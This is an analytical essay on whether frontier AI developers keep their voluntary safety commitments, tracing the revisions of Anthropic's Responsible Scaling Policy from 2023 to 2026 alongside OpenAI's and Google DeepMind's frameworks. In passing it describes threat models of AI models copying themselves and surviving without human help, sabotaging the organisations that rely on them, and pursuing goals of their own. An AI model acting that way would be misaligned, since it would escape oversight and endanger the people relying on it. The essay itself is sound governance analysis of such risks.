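# Frontier AI developers' revisions of their own safety commitments as a test of self-enforcement

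## What did AI developers promise, and what would show that they keep such promises unaided?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, which are rules they set for themselves about which dangerous capabilities to test for, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and what to do if they find them. The strictest of these rules include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as securing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), having it refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and limiting who may use it.

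No government wrote these frameworks, and at first no law required them. Some people argue that this hardly matters because the promises are self-enforcing, meaning that developers will keep them without outside penalties since breaking them would leave developers worse off. No developer wants to cause a catastrophe, they argue, so each will hold back when development becomes dangerous. Developers have revised their promises often enough to test this view. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its own framework between September 2023 and May 2026.

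### From a test to a pause

Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further training if necessary until it does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, is a useful example to trace because Anthropic documented nearly every step.

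The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much to what a search engine offers. The policy's main constraint applied when a model crossed into ASL-3.

Anthropic promised to test each model during training after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, and again every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that falls just short of the threshold at one test should therefore be tested again before it becomes dangerous.

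A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. A model counted as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It also counted if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks that look for early signs of a model copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not keep it below the threshold. Anthropic measured the underlying ability because it estimated that a thief could almost certainly remove the refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost.

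Before training further, Anthropic had to safeguard the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before release, world-class experts had to attack the product and fail to get significant help with a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take many dozens of hours per subject.

If the alarm went off and the security measures were ready, Anthropic would put them in place and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and study the model. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and ask the chief executive and the head of security to decide whether to delete them.

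Anthropic could also conclude that the tests that had halted training were too cautious. It then had to write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training, but nobody outside the company had to agree with its conclusion. The later frameworks have the same weakness, because rules that look firm depend on how the developer interprets its own tests.

### The starting position, July 2023 to May 2024

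The earliest promises included no thresholds and no requirement to pause. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised "internal and external red-teaming", which means paying people to attack a model in search of dangerous behaviour, and a published report with every significant new release. The commitments that mention particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already on the market. A company could test a model, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway without breaking most of its commitments.

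Anthropic's policy followed two months later and was much more strongly worded. In it, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the corresponding safety level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in which it could imagine loosening the rules substantially in consultation with governments.

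Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework states, "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". If a model still scored critical with safeguards, OpenAI could develop it further only to make it safer. For example, a model scored high on weapons if it gave meaningfully improved help that let anyone with an introductory biology course create a threat. OpenAI kept some discretion. It noted that releasing a model only to trusted parties might count as a sufficient safeguard, and it described pausing as the "last resort", though a potentially necessary one.

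Google DeepMind was the third developer to publish a framework, on 17 May 2024, and its wording is looser. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defines thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company wrote that if a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option means that the company did not commit to pausing. Karnofsky, comparing the three frameworks for the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that only Google DeepMind had not specified which safeguards went with which threshold. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, added that the response to a warning should weigh the overall balance of benefits and risks. They called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully working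 by early 2025.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the bluntest commitments of the period, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed alongside the three companies that already had frameworks. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed the agreement to set out "red lines". From here on, a red line means a behaviour or use of AI that no benefit could justify. The signatories set none in Seoul. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with input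 from governments "as appropriate", and publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The texts differ most in who could rewrite them.

| Promise | Who could amend it | Checks on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No procedure; the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same issues took effect | Public reports on major new models; no named auditor |
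| Anthropic, September 2023 | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps to choose the board; Anthropic had to publish changes before they took effect | A designated officer reports to board and Trust every quarter; a channel for staff to report breaches by the time of ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | The chief executive or a delegate, normally on the advice of an internal safety group; the board could reverse the decision | Outside audits of test results, at intervals that the safety group or leadership chooses |
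| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | No named body; the company planned periodic reviews | None yet; the company planned to explore a role for outsiders |
| Seoul commitments, from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, May 2024 | Each signatory, if it explained the change in public | Public reporting, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details |

None of the five texts sets a penalty for breaking it. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the first text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

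Most of the people who promoted these promises did not expect them to work alone. The White House called its list only a first step towards binding obligations. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the Seoul text. Karnofsky said that, in the long run, one should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

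### The case for self-enforcement

There is a serious argument that developers would keep such promises unaided, because they have so much to lose. A developer whose model helped to kill thousands of people could expect lawsuits, a shutdown order and probably the end of its business. In the worst cases, its owners and staff would be among the dead. Releasing one more model a few months earlier cannot be worth that. The developer also knows its models better than any inspector could. On this argument, it would therefore respect the red line out of self-interest, even without a written promise. One of the 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered a milder version, that developers will want to avoid an AI Three Mile Island, after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators.

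The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when the argument holds by modeling two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its technology, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Once the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and the risk stays level or rises as that lead grows. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

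(To be exact, the chance is constant only while the lead over safety is.) What happens depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to start racing from a safe position:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium based only on the current state of play do two level firms keep to the safe pace for good. The quantity is the extra profit growth that both firms enjoy if both race.
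- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, all-out racing stops being an equilibrium, and restraint is one. A leading firm now gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.
- In between, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on how it expects the other to respond.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set *g* at one half, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. Between those limits is a wide range in which two equally selfish firms might or might not hold back.

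This result supports self-enforcement without relying on conscience, law or concern for anyone outside the firm. Fudenberg and Koh note that a firm that did count the harm to society would find restraint easier. But the support depends on the risk being high. When the risk is low, the same self-interest leads firms to race, and a developer that drops a safeguard it believes to be pointless is acting as the theory predicts. The firms in the model also know exactly how large the risk is and where safety stands, which no real developer does. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep new models private for a time before deploying them, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. If the risk is in the middle band, mutual pacing may then survive only if the delay is short.

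Other writers doubt that a company would act on its interest even where the interest is clear. Managers make a company's decisions, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contains the objection that their incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and that start-ups feel pressure to survive as well as to win. A firm that expects to go under if it falls behind has less to lose from a disaster, which weakens the argument from self-interest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the problem of motivated reasoning: people with money, power or a good opinion of themselves at stake may sincerely misjudge the danger. This seems the more damaging objection, because even a developer that is terrified of catastrophe can go too far if it has convinced itself that the danger is further off than it is.

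### Narrow and broad self-interest

"Self-interest" covers two motives that work differently. The narrow one is the wish to avoid catastrophe, while the broad one includes concern for reputation, hiring and keeping staff, and customers' trust. The remark about Three Mile Island involves both motives, since it concerns an accident that companies would fear mostly because of how people would react.

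Developers linked safety to commercial success from the start. The companies in the White House agreement accepted that red-teaming was essential to successful products and public confidence. When Anthropic announced its policy, it compared the tests to those that car and aircraft makers run before a product goes on sale, which ultimately benefit customers. It also hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies would compete to solve safety problems because doing so would allow them to proceed to the next model.

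Narrow self-interest ought to be strongest at the red line, and it gives developers almost no reason to meet smaller duties. A developer that is three weeks late with a system card, the report it publishes with a model on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, has not obviously brought a catastrophe any closer. Its reputation may suffer, so the broad motive still applies. But that motive works only as far as somebody notices and minds, and customers who value safety also want the new model soon. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that there may be some profit motive for safe AI, if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation.

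Rivals also affect the two motives differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leading firm, and a disaster ruins both firms. A lagging firm therefore makes nobody safer by slowing down, and even in the equilibrium with restraint, it races until it catches up. A competitor clause, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do, follows the same logic. Karnofsky suggested such "escape clauses" in 2024, and OpenAI adopted one in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A reputation for safety, by contrast, belongs to the company that earned it and may even be worth more when competitors behave badly.

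Here, keeping a promise "unaided" means keeping it without the outside penalties of fines, court orders and legal duties. Losing customers or staff also hurts a developer, but those losses count as part of the broad motive because they arise in the ordinary course of business. Fear of a law that does not yet exist does not fit clearly into either category.

### Four questions for every case

A record of promises kept and broken can mislead in both directions, so each case needs the same four questions:

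1. Was this a binding moment, a time at which keeping the commitment required the developer to give something up?
2. Which way did the rule move?
3. Did the developer announce and explain the change before it mattered?
4. What did the developer gain or give up?

A promise binds a developer most clearly when a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards are unfinished and a competitor is about to launch. But it can bind earlier. Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 rules would take substantial effort, investment and planning, and a developer that does this work in time to avoid a pause has still given up resources to keep its promise. A promise also binds when a developer rewrites a rule because it foresees an expensive pause, even if the model in question does not exist yet. Outsiders cannot simply take a developer's word that its promises never bound it, because that depends heavily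 on how the developer interprets its own tests.

Companies seldom describe a revision as a weakening, so the way to judge a change is to compare what the old and new texts would require of the same model. If the old text required a pause and the new one requires a discussion among executives, the rule has become weaker, however many pages the company has added elsewhere. Replacing a bad test with a better one does not necessarily weaken a commitment, and in 2023 everyone involved expected to make many such replacements. OpenAI, for example, called its own thresholds speculative.

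The timing of a revision helps show whether a developer has learned something or is avoiding a constraint. A developer that changes a rule a year before any model comes near it, and gives reasons that others can check, may well have learned something. The same change looks more like avoidance if it comes in the week of a launch that would otherwise have broken the rule. Anthropic had committed to publishing changes before they took effect, while the Seoul signatories promised to explain theirs publicly but set no deadline. Openness about changes is limited evidence that a developer keeps its promises, because a company can also be candid and timely about abandoning one.

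To show that a developer keeps its promises unaided, a commitment must have led it to accept a loss it would have preferred to avoid, such as fewer sales, a delayed launch or a contract it turned down. A restriction that also suited the company for other reasons counts for less.

The best evidence for self-enforcement would be a case in which the commitment was binding, the developer kept the rule or made it stricter, it lost something it wanted by doing so, and no authority compelled it. The last condition has become harder to meet. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in February 2026, so good behaviour since then may be partly due to the law. The strongest evidence against self-enforcement would be a case in which the developer weakened or broke a rule just as it began to require a sacrifice,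 explained the change late or not at all, and released the product on schedule. If the broken promise concerned a lesser safeguard, such a case would be direct evidence against the broad motive. It would be evidence against the narrow motive only if the developer had reason to think the danger serious.

Many cases will be mixed, and some should carry no weight at all. If keeping a promise requires no sacrifice, a sincere developer and a cynical one will both keep it, and an observer cannot tell them apart. Most cases from the first year are of this kind. Claude 2 was classed as ASL-2, a level at which Anthropic's rules largely repeated what it had already agreed with the White House, and Google DeepMind did not plan to have its framework in force until early 2025. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" later, within a year or two.

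## How did Anthropic's promise to pause change between 2023 and 2026?

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted two years and five months. The company repeated it in three revisions that loosened many related rules, then withdrew it on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Four smaller revisions had followed by July. The changelog at the back of the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists each revision.

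| Version | In force from | Model release nearby | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Mostly weaker, with one new threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks earlier | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Weaker |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month | Much weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting |
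| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month | Mostly clearer |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month | Stronger |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5, two weeks later | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a month earlier | Mostly weaker |

### The same promise with looser tests

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which is about as strong as the 2023 wording. But it changed how it would decide whether a model needed those safeguards, and most of the changes gave the company more leeway.

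Version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests of 2023 with an affirmative case, a written argument that a model is still far enough from the threshold. It also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six and removed the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic explained that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet predict a precise margin. These are reasonable complaints, but an affirmative case depends more on Anthropic's judgment than a pass-or-fail test does, because its own staff write the case and its own leaders decide whether it is good enough.

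Anthropic also admitted that it had fallen short of several of the old rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late, replaced some of the tasks that measure autonomy without amending the policy, and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had used tests that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had created much risk, which is surely right about the three-day delay. But in three of the four cases, it fell short of a rule and then relaxed or rewrote it.

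Anthropic weakened the rule on self-copying more directly. Previously, a model that succeeded at self-copying tasks was classed as ASL-3. Now success only required Anthropic to test further and prepare safeguards faster, because the company no longer believed that this level of ability called for ASL-3. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's answers. However, it strengthened the policy by adding a threshold, absent from version 1.0, for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

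The most important change to the promise to pause was in a footnote. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the AI governance institute GovAI compare the competitor clauses in the 2023 policy and version 2.0. In 2023 Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency. From version 2.0, it was enough that a rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, though it would have to press the US government for regulation. From October 2024, therefore, the promise to pause depended on what rivals did. OpenAI adopted a similar clause months later. Anthropic listed eleven other changes in its changelog but omitted this one.

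Anthropic made these changes when its promise did not yet fully constrain it, since none of its models had reached ASL-3. The old testing rules did take up staff time, however, and the changes freed some of it.

### The spring before Claude Opus 4

In version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Both changes made the policy more definite by specifying when ASL-3 would no longer be enough.

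In the same update, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model, and promised only to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It reasoned that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels. Anthropic activated ASL-3 less than two months later, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined.

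Version 2.2 changed only a footnote about whom Anthropic had to stop from stealing its model weights under ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly did not have to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

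Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that automate research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself. The argument is coherent, but it would have applied equally well in March, when Anthropic revised the policy without changing this footnote. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company's security would have met the older wording, so they cannot tell whether the launch depended on the change or the change was only editorial. Of the three revisions before 3.0, this one best fits the pattern of avoidance, because Anthropic weakened the rule just before it was due to apply. In Anthropic's favour, it published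 the change and its reasons before the launch, though only a week before.

The best evidence that the policy worked comes from the same month. Anthropic was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold for weapons, and it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. To meet the standard, it had built classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says that the policy led it to build them and that the cost to the company was reasonable. It was willing to spend money and effort to keep its promise, but it had not yet needed to stop anything.

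### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic still introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The second generation of the policy also had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has neither. In it, Anthropic listed the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

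Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic. Williams and Freund quote him as calling the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3". Version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do alone next to what it recommends to everyone:

| If AI systems can ... | Anthropic will, whatever others do ... | Every frontier developer should ... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | argue convincingly that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
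| help expert-backed teams to make new and far worse ones | extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers on the threats | make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can stop states from stealing weights |
| sabotage an organisation that relies on them, such as an AI company | report on their abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | argue convincingly that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
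| automate or dramatically speed up top-level research | pursue security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports | argue convincingly that state-backed users, thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic had previously committed to some of the measures now in the right-hand column, including security that could withstand state attackers. It did not weaken any protection already in place. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if others do the same or it has a clear lead.

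Anthropic removed one threshold while a model was close to it. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 anyway, so it did not avoid the work for that model, but it no longer had to make such a case for the next ones.

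Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with its references to cyberattacks, without explanation. Within weeks, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, a danger for which the new policy set no threshold.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in only two situations, which are described in the policy's appendix on competitors (Appendix A). Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automated research.

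- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a convincing argument of that kind. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge.

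Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any single rival safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it "will not necessarily delay" to do so.

This leaves out the most worrying case, in which Anthropic and one careless rival are level. Anthropic then has no lead and cannot say that every competitor has its risks under control, so it does not have to delay. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the appendix where Anthropic has fallen behind. But when the firms are level and the hazard is in the middle range, whether each holds back depends on what it expects the other to do. Anthropic gives its rivals less reason to hold back by announcing that it will not do so first in that situation.

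The conditions also depend only on a model's ability to transform AI research, so a model that could help design a new pathogen but lacked that ability would never trigger them. Anthropic promises protections of ASL-3 strength for such a model, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not provide even those. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

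### What Anthropic offered instead

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with new duties to plan and report. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap publicly lists safety goals that the company describes as ambitious but achievable, and the company grades its own progress toward them. The goals are not "hard commitments", though Anthropic promised to try not to lower a goal merely because it could not reach it.

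Anthropic has met several of these goals. In February 2026 it aimed to become better at finding jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It was only moderately confident of doing so by 1 January 2027, but it finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). By April it had also launched its planned unconventional security projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a goal from October to produce a policy on how fast AI development itself should go. The completed goals required real work, but Anthropic did not have to hold back a product to reach them.

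Risk Reports are the larger addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its public models, and from internal models that pose significant further risks, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models, and disclosed that it had two unreleased models stronger than Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

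Independent outsiders must review a nearly unredacted version of a report, but only if it both covers a highly capable model and omits so much from its public version that a safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic determines whether a model is highly capable. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish their disagreements.

### The company's reasons

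Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot contain the risk alone. If it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also said that its thresholds had not given governments and other companies the convincing warning it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results and ended after stronger models had appeared. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The highest safety levels might also be impossible for any company to meet, since the research organisation RAND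 judges its own top standard for protecting weights to be "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could meet them easily, but decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy.

As a further reason, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to a very expensive upgrade or a pause. Any strict promise that a developer polices itself has this problem, and the temptation to misread the tests grows with the burden of keeping the promise.

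### Was it a promise?

Critics objected that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on its promise to pause. Few thought it should pause merely because it had made the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the evidence. When somebody complained that version 1.0 of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would stop, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence on pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. He thinks the company and its staff gained a great deal of goodwill this way.

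Hubinger defends himself by saying that he described where the lines were and never said they could not move. He is right about the text, because the board could always amend the policy. But a promise that its maker can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient is worth little to the people who rely on it, and the conversations Habryka describes would have been pointless if everyone had understood the policy that way.

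Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now makes statements of intent rather than commitments. In his view, the company will weigh risks against benefits, and outsiders can decide whether to trust its leaders. He expects Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour to excuse nearly any release. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the new commitments "still have some heft", mainly because outsiders can verify more of them. Bowman conceded that the company had misjudged how governments and competitors would behave.

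Even critics gave Anthropic some credit for how it made the change. Mowshowitz wrote that officially breaking a commitment shows more integrity than quietly breaking it later, and is much better than changing the rules just before a release. Habryka thought the old policy had been unworkable, so Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for having made the promise. This is a limited defence of Anthropic's self-enforcement, because outsiders benefit from knowing that they can no longer count on the promise, but the promise still failed to hold.

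Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively but came to a more favourable view. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, invoke the competitor clause and argue that its extra contribution to the risk was small, or drop the commitment openly. They prefer the last. They also value the reports on internal models and on the reasoning behind each decision to proceed, which no other company published in that form.

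The two researchers also see several losses in the change. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will not have the same effect. Other companies may weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting. Anthropic could also have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals without giving up much, but it did not. The researchers were less alarmed than others about the loss of the pause promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

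No model had forced a pause before version 3.0, but Anthropic rewrote the rule because it expected to need safeguards that it could not deliver alone, so the promise was already beginning to constrain it. The new version made the rule on pausing much weaker. Anthropic explained the change at length on the day it took effect, before any launch depended on it. The company gained the freedom to continue, but it lost some credibility and took on new reporting duties. This is strong evidence that the written promise did not enforce itself. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if its leaders believed that a catastrophe was close, because they argued that pausing alone would not prevent one.

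### How the new rules worked in 2026

After readers of version 3.0 asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it could still pause in situations that Appendix A does not cover. By version 3.4, the wording was that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in such cases. This only clarifies the policy, since the company had always been free to pause. Version 3.2 did strengthen the policy, by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an external review and requiring its approval of the reviewers.

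Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to cross in one way and easier in another. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping an expert-backed team. Now it has to replace the scarce world-class specialist whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. But the weapon only has to be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it.

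The research threshold also kept shifting, which matters more because the promises to delay depend on it. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. This is harder to meet, since twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

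Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold further. It excludes cases where AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays flat because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic excluded these cases because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. The same version requires Anthropic to give the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular-clearance staff as before, although Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version.

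Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The result was so close that the threshold's wording matters a great deal, and Anthropic had changed that wording a week before 15 July.

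The review also gave an idea of what outside scrutiny can achieve. METR saw extensive private data and published its disagreement. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore cannot check METR's conclusion.

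On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, which reflects poorly on a policy whose main remaining strength is openness.

Williams and Freund trace this threshold back to the higher research threshold of the old policy, for which Anthropic had promised safeguards beyond ASL-3. The definition has since changed, but under the old text a company without those safeguards would have had to stop at roughly this point or invoke its competitor clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic had to deliver the research projects, logs, tests and reports it had planned. It had to delay only if one of the two situations in Appendix A also applied.

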